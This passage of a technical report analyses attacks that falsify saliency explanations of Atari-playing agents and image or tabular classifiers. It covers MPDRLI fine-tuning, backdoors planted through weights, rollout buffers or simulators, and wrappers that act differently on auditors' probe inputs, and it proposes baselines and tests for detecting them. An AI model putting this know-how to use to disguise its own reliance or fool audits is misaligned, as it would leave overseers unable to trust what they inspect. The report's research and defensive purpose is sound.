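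An engineer who recomputes the maps should therefore check both the signed and absolute versions. A ball that is missing from the signed map but bright in the absolute one would be a warning sign, though not proof, because a clean agent's "down" maps can look the same.

### What the objective leaves undecided

Huai and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as hiding which features "are really most important" for the action. By that description, the saliency map would be wrong about which features the agent relies on, but nothing in the attack's objective requires this. The Bellman term depends on the scores the network gives in recorded states, and the penalty depends on the slopes of those scores. Neither measures what the agent would do if one feature changed by itself.

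The two-feature agent shows this exactly. As before, the opponent's paddle x₂ always matches the ball x₁ in the recorded games. This small example covers only states with the ball above the agent's paddle, where the clean agent moves up, and sets k to 1, so the penalty applies only to the ball. The last column of the table gives the action when the ball is above the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle is below the agent's.

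| Agent | "Up" score | "Down" score | Gradient of "up" score | Penalty | Action at (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2x₁ | −2x₁ | (2, 0) | 7.4 | Up |
| Tampered, still follows the ball | −8x₁ + 10x₂ | −12x₁ + 10x₂ | (−8, 10) | 0.0003 | Up |
| Tampered, no longer follows the ball | −8x₁ + 10x₂ | 8x₁ − 10x₂ | (−8, 10) | 0.0003 | Down |

Whenever x₂ = x₁, all three agents score "up" as 2x₁ and "down" as −2x₁, so they have the same Bellman error and play identically. The two tampered agents also have the same "up" map and the same penalty, so the objective has the same value for both. One of them follows the ball in every situation because its two scores always differ by 4x₁, but the other moves the wrong way once the opponent stops tracking the ball.

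The agent that still follows the ball has a new saliency map because both of its scores include the term 10(x₂ − x₁). Further training would normally remove a shared term from a deep Q-network, but this one is zero in every recorded state, so it does not affect the Bellman term of the loss.

In a real game the opponent tracks the ball imperfectly, and an agent that stopped following the ball would sometimes miss, so changing which features the agent relies on would lose more reward. Fine-tuning would then be more likely to distort the slopes and leave the actions alone. But it might well change the agent's reliance too, and the mix of the two effects could differ between games. Measuring that mix requires an experiment on the finished agent, such as altering the features that each map marks and comparing the effect on its actions. Heo and colleagues ran such a test on a manipulated classifier,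 but Huai and colleagues report none for their agents.

The explainer must also be differentiable, because lowering a saliency score through training requires computing how that score responds to each weight in the network. Gradient maps are differentiable, and Huai and colleagues use them in all their poisoning experiments. Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps would also work, because they consist of squared differences between network outputs, but each map takes 256 altered frames, which would make fine-tuning far slower. An explainer that counted how often an alteration changes the agent's chosen action would not work, because the count stays constant under small changes in the weights and then jumps, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust them.

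The attacker therefore has to guess which explainer the recipient will use, or hope that a change aimed at one also works on others. The agent's training algorithm limits the attacker less. Huai and colleagues tested the MPDRLI poisoning only on a deep Q-network, but they expect it to extend "naturally" to other algorithms. If anything, an actor-critic agent should be easier to attack when the explainer uses its logits, because adding the same term to every logit never affects the actions, so the term need not be zero in the recorded states.

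### Who could tamper with an agent

The attacker in MPDRLI is a model supplier, or someone posing as one. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that this position is strong because people who reuse a published agent tend to leave its architecture, settings and supporting code unchanged, as even minor changes can make it perform much worse. An attacker can take a sound agent from a public repository, edit its weights and upload it again under a similar name.

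Vyas and colleagues demonstrate such an edit on agents for six Atari games. Their attack, InfrectroRL, needs neither training data nor fine-tuning and takes minutes on a graphics processor. It plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern of bright pixels. The attack confirms that someone can tamper with a finished agent using little computation, but it is designed to control actions and provides no evidence about saliency maps.

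Unlike everyone else in the chain, a supplier of either kind has both the clean and the tampered agent, and can compare their returns and saliency maps before releasing anything. The recipient normally has only the tampered agent.

Tampering can also enter through the software that trains the agent. Vyas and colleagues' other attack, TrojanentRL, hides in the rollout buffer, which stores recent experience until training uses it. The malicious buffer changes some of the stored observations and rewards so that the agent learns a backdoor. A team that trains its own agent from scratch is still exposed, and retraining doesn't help as long as the same buffer remains in use. Vyas and colleagues cite a precedent from ordinary software, the malicious package torchtriton, which exploited the order in which an installer looks for packages.

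This result also concerns backdoors. A rollout buffer handles experience but does not compute the training loss, so it offers no obvious place for MPDRLI's saliency penalty. An attacker who controlled the buffer would have to change the explanations through the data alone. Zhang, Gao and Su (2021) did this on two real-world datasets in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, but their models make single predictions and do not act in an environment. A compromised library that computes the loss would threaten explanations more directly, since it could in principle add a penalty like MPDRLI's during normal training.

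An intruder on the training machine can reach the same data without supplying any software. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumes an intruder who sees the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and can alter the observations and rewards at a small fraction of the steps. Earlier backdoor attacks worked in what the paper calls the inner loop, where the attacker must decide at each step whether to interfere. SleeperNets works in the outer loop, where the attacker waits until an episode is over, picks the steps to alter at random, and uses the complete record to calculate their altered rewards. The attack's formal goal has two parts. One is to keep the agent's expected return close to a clean agent's, which matches the first condition for an attack on explanations. The other concerns the action the agent takes when the trigger appears, which an attack on explanations would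 replace with a condition on the saliency maps.

Some agents, such as certain robots and recommendation systems, learn from rewards that people provide. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a user who deliberately gives false feedback to make the agent perform badly, whereas the attacks in this report leave the agent's return intact.

The maker of a simulator has less access than an intruder but may attract less suspicion. Many simulators only receive actions and return states, while the user's own code computes the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this access is enough to plant a backdoor. The attack, Daze, occasionally inserts a trigger into a state during training. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator ignores that action and continues normally. If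 the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. Random actions usually earn less reward, so the agent learns to take the chosen action when it sees the trigger, although the attacker never sees or alters a reward. The attack worked in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and backdoors learned in simulation also took effect on two physical robots.

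Daze changes what agents do when they see a trigger, and its experiments measured those actions and the ordinary return, not explanations. However, a simulator's maker can directly influence saliency by deciding which features vary together. The Pong agents that failed against a changed or hidden opponent had apparently come to depend on that opponent in ordinary games, and a malicious maker could encourage such dependence deliberately. The agent would then rely on different features, and its saliency map would correctly show this. But the maker could not control the map nearly as precisely as someone with access to the weights.

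## What experiments on reinforcement learning agents have found

Huai and colleagues tested MPDRLI on agents for three Atari games. The tampered agents earned about as much reward as the clean ones, and in Pong the clean and tampered agents' saliency maps shared no more top pixels than two random selections would. These appear to be the only published experiments on a training-time attack against an agent's explanations. They include no comparison between clean agents, so it is hard to judge how unusual the change in the maps was.

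### The poisoning experiments of 2020

The poisoned agents were deep Q-networks with three convolutional layers, a layer of 512 units and one output per action. The explainer was gradient saliency on 84 × 84 frames, with k = 706 and λ = 1. The researchers also trained actor-critic agents but did not poison them.

Huai and colleagues tested whether the attack preserved the return by plotting the reward of tampered and untampered agents in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They describe the two curves in each game as similar and the loss as minor, but they quote no scores and do not state how many agents or test games each curve averages. Readers therefore cannot compare the loss with the ordinary variation between batches of games, which is the natural standard for judging ε.

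It is also unclear from the curves how much training the attack requires. Their horizontal axes extend to 25 million time steps in Pong and Breakout and to 20 million in Space Invaders, but Huai and colleagues do not explain whether these are steps of fine-tuning or of play. If they are fine-tuning steps, the attacker did much more than make small adjustments to a trained agent.

To test the explanations, the researchers let the clean agent play one game and selected up to 99 states from it, each with the action the agent took. For each state, they computed both agents' maps and counted how many of the clean map's top k pixels were also in the tampered map's top k. Frames from a single game resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated frames would. Huai and colleagues do not say whether they also used this game for fine-tuning. If they did, the attack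 might work less well on new games.

In Pong, the overlap at k = 706 was around 0.10. For Breakout, and for a second experiment with k = 1,058 (15% of the pixels), the researchers plot the overlap without giving numbers and describe the maps as significantly different. For Space Invaders, they report only the return, not the overlap.

### What an overlap of 0.10 means

Two random selections of k pixels from a frame of N pixels share a fraction k/N of their pixels on average, which is 0.10 for k = 706. For a single frame, the overlap would usually be between 0.08 and 0.12. The tampered Pong map therefore agreed with the clean one about as much as a random selection would.

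For k = 1,058, chance alone gives 0.15, so raw overlaps for different values of k are not comparable. A corrected score solves this:

(overlap − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

The corrected overlap equals 1 for identical selections and averages 0 for unrelated ones. A raw overlap of 0.30 becomes 0.22 after correction at k = 706 and 0.18 at k = 1,058.

An attack can also push the overlap below chance. The penalty in MPDRLI lowers the scores of the 706 pixels that the clean map ranked highest, so complete success would give an overlap of 0. At an overlap of 0.10, about 71 of those pixels are still in the top 706. The chance level may be higher than k/N, which applies only if highlights could be anywhere in the frame. If both agents' top pixels always lay in the same half of the screen, random placement within that half would give an overlap of 0.20.

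Whether the ball stays in the top 706 pixels barely affects the overlap, which counts all 706 equally. The ball and both paddles together cover only about 30 pixels of a Pong frame at this size, so most of the top 706 must be background, however closely the agent follows the objects. If the ball, at roughly two pixels, stayed at the top of both maps while the rest of each top 706 was random, the expected overlap would be 0.102, which is indistinguishable from "around 0.10". If both paddles stayed at the top as well, it would be 0.13.

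Highlights that spread beyond the objects would be easier to detect. If both maps kept a 10 × 10 patch around the ball in their top 706 pixels, the expected overlap would rise to 0.22, well above the reported value. The penalty also acts most strongly on the highest-scoring pixels, so if the clean map highlighted the ball, that highlight probably faded. But Huai and colleagues do not report the ball's own score before and after the attack, which an engineer would want to see.

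### How much clean agents differ

Huai and colleagues compare each tampered agent only with the agent it came from. To find out how much of the change the saliency penalty caused, they could have also fine-tuned the clean agent for the same number of steps without the penalty (λ = 0). The overlap might well be high after this fine-tuning, because the new agent would start from the original's weights and probably keep much of the incidental pattern in its background saliency.

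An engineer who suspects that a downloaded agent has been tampered with does not have the original for comparison, and can at best train a reference agent from new starting weights. The relevant baseline is therefore the overlap between two clean agents trained separately. If that is also about 0.10, a low overlap between the downloaded agent and the reference agent is not evidence of tampering.

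The most useful evidence on natural variation comes from *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025). They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, are actor-critic methods. The others are the deep Q-network (DQN) and its variant QR-DQN, which predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. All four used the same convolutional design.

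The researchers' main explainer was layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. They added up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged the result over 50 frames, using the same frames for every agent in a game.

In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN agents finished training with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Differences in skill do not explain the gap, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400 points. DQN scored about 200.

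Beylier and colleagues tested the pattern across games by measuring the distance between the object profiles of every pair of agents and ranking these distances. Their statistic R is near 0 if pairs trained with the same algorithm are no closer than mixed pairs (those trained with different algorithms), and 1 if every same-algorithm pair is closer than every mixed pair. R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. They repeated the analysis on Breakout and Space Invaders with three other explainers, including plain gradients and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, and again found clear differences between algorithms.

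Changing one setting of a single algorithm can have a similar effect. DQN and QR-DQN train on past experiences stored in a replay buffer. When Beylier and colleagues enlarged this buffer, the share of saliency on the bricks in Breakout rose from about 25% to about 60%, although scores stayed similar. These figures come from only three agents per setting, and QR-DQN responded less strongly.

Clean agents with the same score can therefore have very different maps if they were trained with different recipes, while agents trained with the same recipe have more similar maps. An engineer who doesn't know how a Breakout agent was trained should not treat a 40-point shift in the bricks' share as a sign of tampering. If the engineer knows the recipe, a much smaller shift could be suspicious.

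Beylier and colleagues compared objects rather than individual pixels, so these results do not provide the missing baseline for top-k overlap. That baseline may be low. In their own version of Pong, more than 60% of the saliency in both gradient maps and blur maps fell on the background. If much of this background saliency is noise that varies with the starting weights, two clean agents could agree about every object and still have a top-706 overlap only slightly above chance.

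The study also found that saliency shifts during ordinary training, which is a reason to run the λ = 0 comparison. In Breakout, the saliency of all four types of agent first shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle. In the DQN and QR-DQN agents, it later shifted gradually back to the bricks. Most of the movement came early in training, so the saliency of a finished agent, like those Huai and colleagues poisoned, may change less.

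### Other ways to measure the change

Rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels and so avoids the choice of k. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pixel's rank in one map and its rank in the other. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 on average for unrelated maps. Beylier and colleagues mention related measures in work by Guo and colleagues (2021), who used correlation coefficients and Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the maps of PPO agents with where human players looked.

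Other measures describe one map at a time, and an investigator compares their values before and after an attack. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, a benchmark of attacks on agents during use, define three of them. They first scale the map so that its scores S(i, j) are non-negative and add up to 1. A signed gradient map would need absolute values first. For a target region Ω with its centre at c, the measures are:

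- saliency mass on the target: Σ S(i, j), summed over the pixels in Ω
- distance of the centre: ‖Σ S(i, j)·(i, j) − c‖, the distance from the map's centre of mass to the target's centre
- entropy: −Σ S(i, j) log S(i, j), which is higher the more evenly the saliency spreads over the frame

The table compares four of these five measures on an imaginary Pong map. In the clean map, the 30 pixels of the ball and paddles have the highest scores. Each row shows a different rearrangement of the same scores, and the values for the shuffled maps are averages.

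| Change to the clean map | Top-706 overlap | Rank correlation | Saliency mass on ball and paddles | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and paddles swap scores with the 30 lowest-scoring pixels | 0.96 | 0.95 | Falls to its minimum | Same |
| Ball and paddles keep their scores, all other pixels shuffled | 0.13 | 0.01 | Same | Same |
| All pixels shuffled | 0.10 | 0 | Falls to 0.4% | Same |

The engineer with the downloaded Pong agent would most want to detect the change in the first row, where every object has gone dark. Top-k overlap and rank correlation barely change there because the background dominates both. In the second row, both metrics indicate an almost complete change, although the objects are exactly as bright as before. Saliency mass is more useful in both cases, but it requires someone to mark the objects first and doesn't show where the rest of the saliency has gone.

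Saliency mass needs a chance baseline too. A uniform map gives a target its share of the frame's area, or 0.4% for a target of 30 pixels in a frame of 7,056. Larger objects also tend to score higher for reasons unrelated to learning. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, the ball received substantially more saliency even before training began.

Entropy is the same throughout the table because it depends only on the scores, not their positions. It could reveal an attack that blurred a sharp map, but not one that moved a sharp highlight from the ball to a corner. The centre's distance from the ball does depend on position, but it can be misleading when a map has several highlights. If a map highlights only the two paddles, equally strongly, its centre is halfway between them. If the ball is also there, the distance is 0 even though the map doesn't highlight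 the ball.

The saliency results in *ARB4WM* show how these measures can disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested four agents that learn an internal model of their environment, using a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. They made small changes to a single 64 × 64 frame and computed saliency maps by covering patches of the frame and measuring how the agent's intended action changed. The attacks did not alter the agents' training or weights, so the results provide no evidence about poisoning.

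Averaged over five attacks, the saliency mass on the target fell for all four agents, for example from 0.030 to 0.018 for R2-Dreamer. The map's centre moved away from the target for two agents, by 1.9 and 2.9 pixels, and towards it for the other two, by 1.0 and 1.3 pixels. Someone who looked only at the centre would therefore conclude that the attacks had improved two of the maps. Entropy stayed close to 0.98 and changed by at most 0.005. These values are presumably on a scale where 1 is a uniform map, since the formula itself would reach 8.3 for a frame of this size. Zhang and colleagues advise reading the three measures together and treat results from one frame as supplementary.

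### Other explainers and actual reliance

Huai and colleagues tested the poisoned agents only with gradient saliency, the explainer that the attack targeted. Blur maps or object saliency might also have changed, depending on how fine-tuning lowered the gradients, because ripples hardly affect blur maps but a large shared term can change them.

A test of whether tampering corrupts an agent's explanations would have to compare each explainer's map of the tampered agent with its map of the clean one, because different explainers produce different maps even for clean agents. In Beylier and colleagues' Breakout experiments, a smoothed version of the gradient map put more weight on the bricks for A2C and PPO than the other three explainers did. In Pong, gradient and blur maps marked the agent's displayed score more strongly than layer-wise relevance propagation did.

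The experiments also don't establish whether the poisoned agents had come to rely on different parts of the input or the saliency maps were inaccurate. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating what a saliency map suggests as a hypothesis and testing it with counterfactual experiments, in which researchers change something in the game and observe how the agent responds.

When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks in Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This shows that the agents whose maps marked the bricks did depend on how the bricks looked.

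The same approach would work for a poisoned Pong agent. Researchers could change the ball in some frames and the newly highlighted background in others, but nobody appears to have done this for MPDRLI.

### Later attacks on agents

Huai and colleagues expected their attack to extend to other learning algorithms, but no experiment published between 2021 and 2026 seems to have tested this. There also seems to be no training-time attack on explanations in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint forces. Researchers have since attacked agents in many of these settings, but with other aims.

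*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a different kind of attack, whose strength is adjusted according to how much of the agent's reward it should leave intact. A parameter α sets this level. On an already trained agent, lower values of α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, while values close to 1 left performance nearly normal. MPDRLI is also designed to preserve reward, but it does so to hide changes to the saliency maps.

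Several attacks tamper with rewards during training. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests attacks on DQN, PPO and SAC (an actor-critic method common in continuous control) in classic control problems and simulated robots. These attacks corrupt the reward at a small fraction of training steps to make the agent perform badly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, also poison rewards in such environments, but to plant a backdoor. Both attacks are meant to control the agent's policy, so any change in its saliency maps would be a side effect.

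*TooBadRL* (2025) uses explanations to support an attack on an agent's behaviour and is not designed to falsify them. This method for optimizing backdoor triggers estimates SHAP values, which divide the credit for a network's output among its input features. To estimate them for an agent, the method keeps some features of a state, replaces the others with their averages over a set of background states, and records the policy's output. After many such trials, it fits a linear model whose coefficients are the features' scores. The mixed states may never occur in normal operation, so SHAP, like the blur method, depends on off-distribution inputs.

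Cheng and colleagues describe similar uses in their survey. One attack on cooperating agents perturbs the parts of the state a saliency method marks as important. Others force an agent to take poor actions at the time steps an explainer identifies as crucial, in one case just 10% of them. These attackers benefit from accurate explanations, whereas MPDRLI is designed to make explanations useless.

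The closest independent support for MPDRLI comes from Xing and colleagues' work on clearer maps, which also changed gradient maps while performance stayed similar. But their method penalized changes in the agent's action probabilities and dimmed only unimportant pixels. Only the 2020 experiments provide evidence that an attacker can dim the most important pixels without such a penalty and without a serious loss of reward.

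## How the explanations of classifiers have been manipulated

Huai and colleagues attacked one type of agent and one explainer. Researchers have attacked classifiers, which assign an image or a row of data to a category, with more methods and against more explainers. Their results suggest other attacks that might work on an agent, although some would be harder on a program that acts.

### Fine-tuning image classifiers

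In Heo and colleagues' study, the attacker has the classifier's weights and training images, whereas MPDRLI's attacker lacks the training data and has to use recorded games instead. The attacker fine-tunes the network with an objective like MPDRLI's, but with the usual classification loss instead of the Bellman error. Heo and colleagues applied this to VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which had already been trained to recognize the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection. They aimed the saliency penalty at either Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

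"Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation" tests four penalties. Top-k fooling, the closest to MPDRLI, lowers the map's values at the pixels that the original map ranked highest. Location fooling shifts the highlighted area of every map towards a fixed region, such as the image's border, and center-mass fooling moves the map's centre away from its original position. Active fooling swaps the maps of two categories, so that in a picture of an elephant and a fire engine, the map for "elephant" highlights the fire engine.

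The original networks ranked the correct category first for 72.4% to 76.1% of the validation images, and manipulation lowered this accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Heo and colleagues counted an image as fooled if its map came close enough to the attacker's goal, using cutoffs they chose themselves. Top-k fooling worked on at least 96% of 10,000 validation images when it targeted Grad-CAM, and on 54% to 96% when it targeted LRP. Fine-tuning had not used these images, so the attack also worked on new inputs. Active fooling was less dependable, since against LRP it worked on about 95% of test images for VGG19 but on none for DenseNet121.

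The researchers used top-k fooling to alter the Grad-CAM maps of a DenseNet121, then tested whether the pixels it relied on had changed. They changed pixels in the order of importance given by each map and measured how far the prediction scores of the original and manipulated networks fell. When they followed the original map, both scores fell by almost the same amount. When they followed the manipulated map, both fell less than when pixels were changed in random order. The manipulated network therefore still relied on much the same pixels as before, and its new map pointed to pixels that mattered less than random ones. This is misreported reliance, though the test covers only one network and one penalty, and the altered images fall outside the distribution the network was trained on.

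DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, now lists this kind of weight manipulation as one way to test how robust an explainer is.

### Models that behave differently on artificial inputs

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, consider a company that wants to use a biased classifier and lets auditors query it but not inspect it. The auditors use SHAP or LIME, a similar explainer that also fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of an input. Most of these copies look unlike real data, so the company can treat them differently. It wraps the biased classifier f in a new classifier e:

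e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where ψ is a harmless rule that ignores race and gender. To decide which case applies, the company alters some real records itself and trains a second classifier, the detector, to tell them from the originals.

The researchers tested the method on records of 6,172 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Their biased classifiers used only race or gender. When ψ used a single harmless feature, that feature replaced the sensitive one at the top of LIME's ranking for every held-out defendant and community, and for 91% of the loan applicants. In one LIME explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the harmless feature received a coefficient of magnitude 0.42.

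The attack was less effective against SHAP, removing the sensitive feature from first place in 84% of COMPAS cases, 85% of loan cases and all the community cases. When ψ combined two harmless features, the rate fell to 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of community cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement that its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features.

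The study measures how often e agrees with f on real data, not how much accuracy e loses. The classifiers built to fool LIME always agreed with f. Those built to fool SHAP agreed with f in 91% of COMPAS cases, 80% of loan cases and 75% of community cases. On real data, e can differ from f only when the detector mistakes a real record for an artificial one and passes it to ψ. If ψ matches f half the time by chance, 75% agreement means the detector misjudged about half of the real communities.

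*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates the attack to test whether auditors can detect it, and *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) proposes a defence. In *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (2024), Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger fool LIME by altering the model itself. Their attack exploits the gap between the scores a model assigns to the categories and the single category it picks.

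*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the model's internals. The attack makes small random changes to the model's ranking of cases, and the paper reports that SHAP then assigns almost no importance to protected features. But these changes alter the outputs and improve measured fairness, so part of the effect may be a real drop in the features' influence.

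### Changing only the training data

In a 2021 study of data poisoning, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the classifier's architecture and weights but can only add or modify training examples. The attacker picks one future input and the saliency map it should receive, then creates poisoned examples by slightly altering copies of that input and of training examples from the same category. These examples surround the chosen input in the network's internal representation, so training on them strongly affects how the network processes it.

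Training on the poisoned examples changes the network the attacker designed them for, so the method repeats three steps. It finds which weight change would bring the map closer to the target, adjusts the examples so that ordinary training favours that change, and trains the network on them for one step. Averaging over several networks with different starting weights makes the examples less dependent on a single training run.

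Zhang and colleagues tested ten inputs from a dataset of dog photographs and ten from a dataset of medical records from a study of bone fractures. They attacked gradient maps and class activation maps (a forerunner of Grad-CAM) and measured success by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features highlighted in both the manipulated map and the attacker's target, divided by the number highlighted in either. On the photographs, the similarity reached 0.22 for gradient maps and 0.31 for activation maps, compared with 0.05 and 0.07 for a simpler poisoning method. On the medical records, it was 0.08 for gradient maps and 0.40 for activation maps. If two maps highlight equally many features, a Jaccard similarity of 0.22 corresponds to an overlap of 0.36.

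This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the study does not report how similar the target was to the unpoisoned network's map, so readers cannot tell how much of the match was there already. It also gives no accuracy figures, although preserving accuracy is one of the attack's goals. Poisoned examples typically made up less than 10% of the training set, but for the dog photographs that could still mean up to about 1,850 poisoned images to change the explanation of a single image.

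### False explanations behind a trigger

An attacker who controls training can also leave the maps alone until a trigger appears. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, fine-tune a trained classifier on a mixture of ordinary images and images that contain the trigger. For each image, the loss is

(1 − λ) · classification loss + λ · distance between the image's map and its target map.

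For ordinary images, the target is the map that the original network produced. For images with the trigger, it depends on the attacker's aim:

- To falsify only the explanation, the attacker chooses a new map and keeps the correct category.
- In a red-herring attack, the trigger also changes the predicted category, and the false map draws attention away from the trigger.
- In a full disguise, the trigger changes the category but the map stays as it was.

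Minimizing this loss involves second derivatives, because a gradient map is already a derivative. The common activation function ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero, which hinders training. Noppel and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation during fine-tuning and restore it afterwards.

In the final version of the study, published in 2023, the classifier sorted small photographs into ten categories with 91.9% accuracy, and the trigger was a square covering 1.6% of the image. The attacks worked against gradient maps, Grad-CAM and a propagation-based explainer. When the attack changed only the explanation, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on ordinary images and by about 3 to 10 points on images with the trigger. When the attack also changed the prediction to disguise the trigger fully, the trigger produced the attacker's category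 at least 99.8% of the time. The explanation map for an ordinary backdoor largely reveals the trigger, but the disguise reduced the overlap between the trigger and the highlighted area from 0.71 to less than 0.01.

A trigger can also restore a manipulated network's original explanations. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes an attack by Viering and colleagues in which the altered network gives false Grad-CAM maps unless the trigger is present. A dishonest supplier could use such a trigger to produce reassuring maps for a demonstration.

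Recent work has also looked for attacks that require less access. *eXIAA* (2025) argues that earlier attacks received too little attention because requirements such as changing a model's weights made them impractical. Its attack alters the input image instead. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) poisons the training data to plant a backdoor that controls the prediction, then makes small changes to each input to falsify the explanation. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, extend the study of fairwashing (making a biased model look fair), manipulated explanations and backdoors to cybersecurity applications.

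### When fooling one explainer fools another

If an attack worked only on the explainer it targeted, a second explainer would expose it. The table gives Heo and colleagues' success rates (%) for top-k fooling. All three kinds of map come from a late layer of the network.

| Network | Explainer attacked | LRP fooled | Grad-CAM fooled | Gradient map fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | LRP | 96.3 | 31.5 | 9.8 |
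| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 30.9 | 96.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 61.5 | 46.3 | 19.3 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 5.3 | 99.9 | 0.3 |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 53.8 | 62.3 | 66.7 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 1.9 | 98.3 | 3.7 |

Attacks on LRP often fooled the other two explainers too, and on DenseNet121 they fooled those two more often than LRP itself. Attacks on Grad-CAM mostly fooled only Grad-CAM. None of the attacks in the table targeted gradient maps, which the researchers found too noisy at that layer. The table therefore provides no evidence on whether an attack that targets gradients, such as MPDRLI, would also fool other explainers.

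Attacks also transferred inconsistently between explainers in the other studies. Classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those built to fool SHAP fooled LIME to varying degrees. Noppel and colleagues saw some transfer between Grad-CAM and the propagation-based explainer but little between the other pairs. However, they could fool all three explainers at once by including them all in the loss. A second explainer therefore helps most when the attacker has not anticipated it.

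The same applies to SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the input. Heo and colleagues attacked VGG19's plain gradient maps and found that the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false only after the network had lost about 10% of its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct category is among the network's first five guesses). When Noppel and colleagues included SmoothGrad in the attack's loss function, the attack succeeded and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 89% and 90%. They used much smaller images and a much smaller network, so the two accuracy results are not directly comparable.

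Disagreement between explainers is also weak evidence of tampering. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What carries over to agents

The penalty-based attack is the only one that researchers have demonstrated on agents, in Huai and colleagues' experiments with deep Q-networks and gradient maps. Even this case differs from attacking a classifier, because a deep Q-network's training targets change whenever training updates the frozen copy of the network that supplies them, while an image's correct category stays the same throughout fine-tuning.

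Moving targets could make tampering harder, because errors in the scores pass into later targets, but they could also help the tampering persist. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same term to every action's score, and this term depends on the score display, so it hardly changes from frame to frame. The agent would choose the same actions, but its gradient maps would highlight the score display. Each refresh of the targets would multiply the term by γ. At γ = 0.99, a refresh would remove only about 1% of it, and 37% would remain after 100 refreshes. Whether this happens in practice is untested.

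A small loss of accuracy in a classifier does not imply a small loss of return in an agent. If a classifier mislabels an additional 2% of images, its accuracy falls by two percentage points, and its mistakes do not affect which image comes next. If an agent acts differently in 2% of states, chosen independently, it has only a 13% chance of completing 100 steps without a changed action, and each changed action can lead to states it would not otherwise have reached. These changes may have no effect on the return, or they may make the agent lose the game.

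The wrapper of Slack and colleagues is only a plausible threat to agents, but it could exploit perturbation maps. In the two-feature Pong game, where the opponent's paddle (x₂) always matches the ball (x₁), the clean agent scores "up" as 2x₁ and "down" as −2x₁. The attacker adds a rule that makes the agent use 2x₂ and −2x₂ whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. They never differ on real frames, so the agent still follows the ball. If the explainer blurs the ball, resetting x₁ from 0.5 to 0, the scores stay the same and the ball gets a saliency of 0. If it blurs the opponent's paddle instead, both scores become 0 and the paddle gets a saliency of ½(1² + 1²) = 1. For the clean agent, the ball's saliency is 1 and the paddle's is 0.

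In a real game the two features sometimes differ, and the hidden rule would then control the agent's moves. A wrong move could lead to an unusual screen, which might trigger the rule again, so detector errors that would spoil only one of a classifier's predictions could make an agent lose a whole rally. The attacker would also have to hide the rule in the network's weights, since anyone who downloads the agent could notice an extra program wrapped around it. Hegde and colleagues' attack on LIME suggests that manipulating the model itself can work, but only for classifiers.

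Poisoned data could plausibly change an agent's explanations too, but the method of Zhang and colleagues does not suit agents well. Its poisoned examples stay in a fixed training set, whereas a replay buffer discards old experiences to make room for new ones, which depend on the agent's changing behaviour. The method also changes the explanation map of one chosen input, which an agent may never see again in exactly that form.

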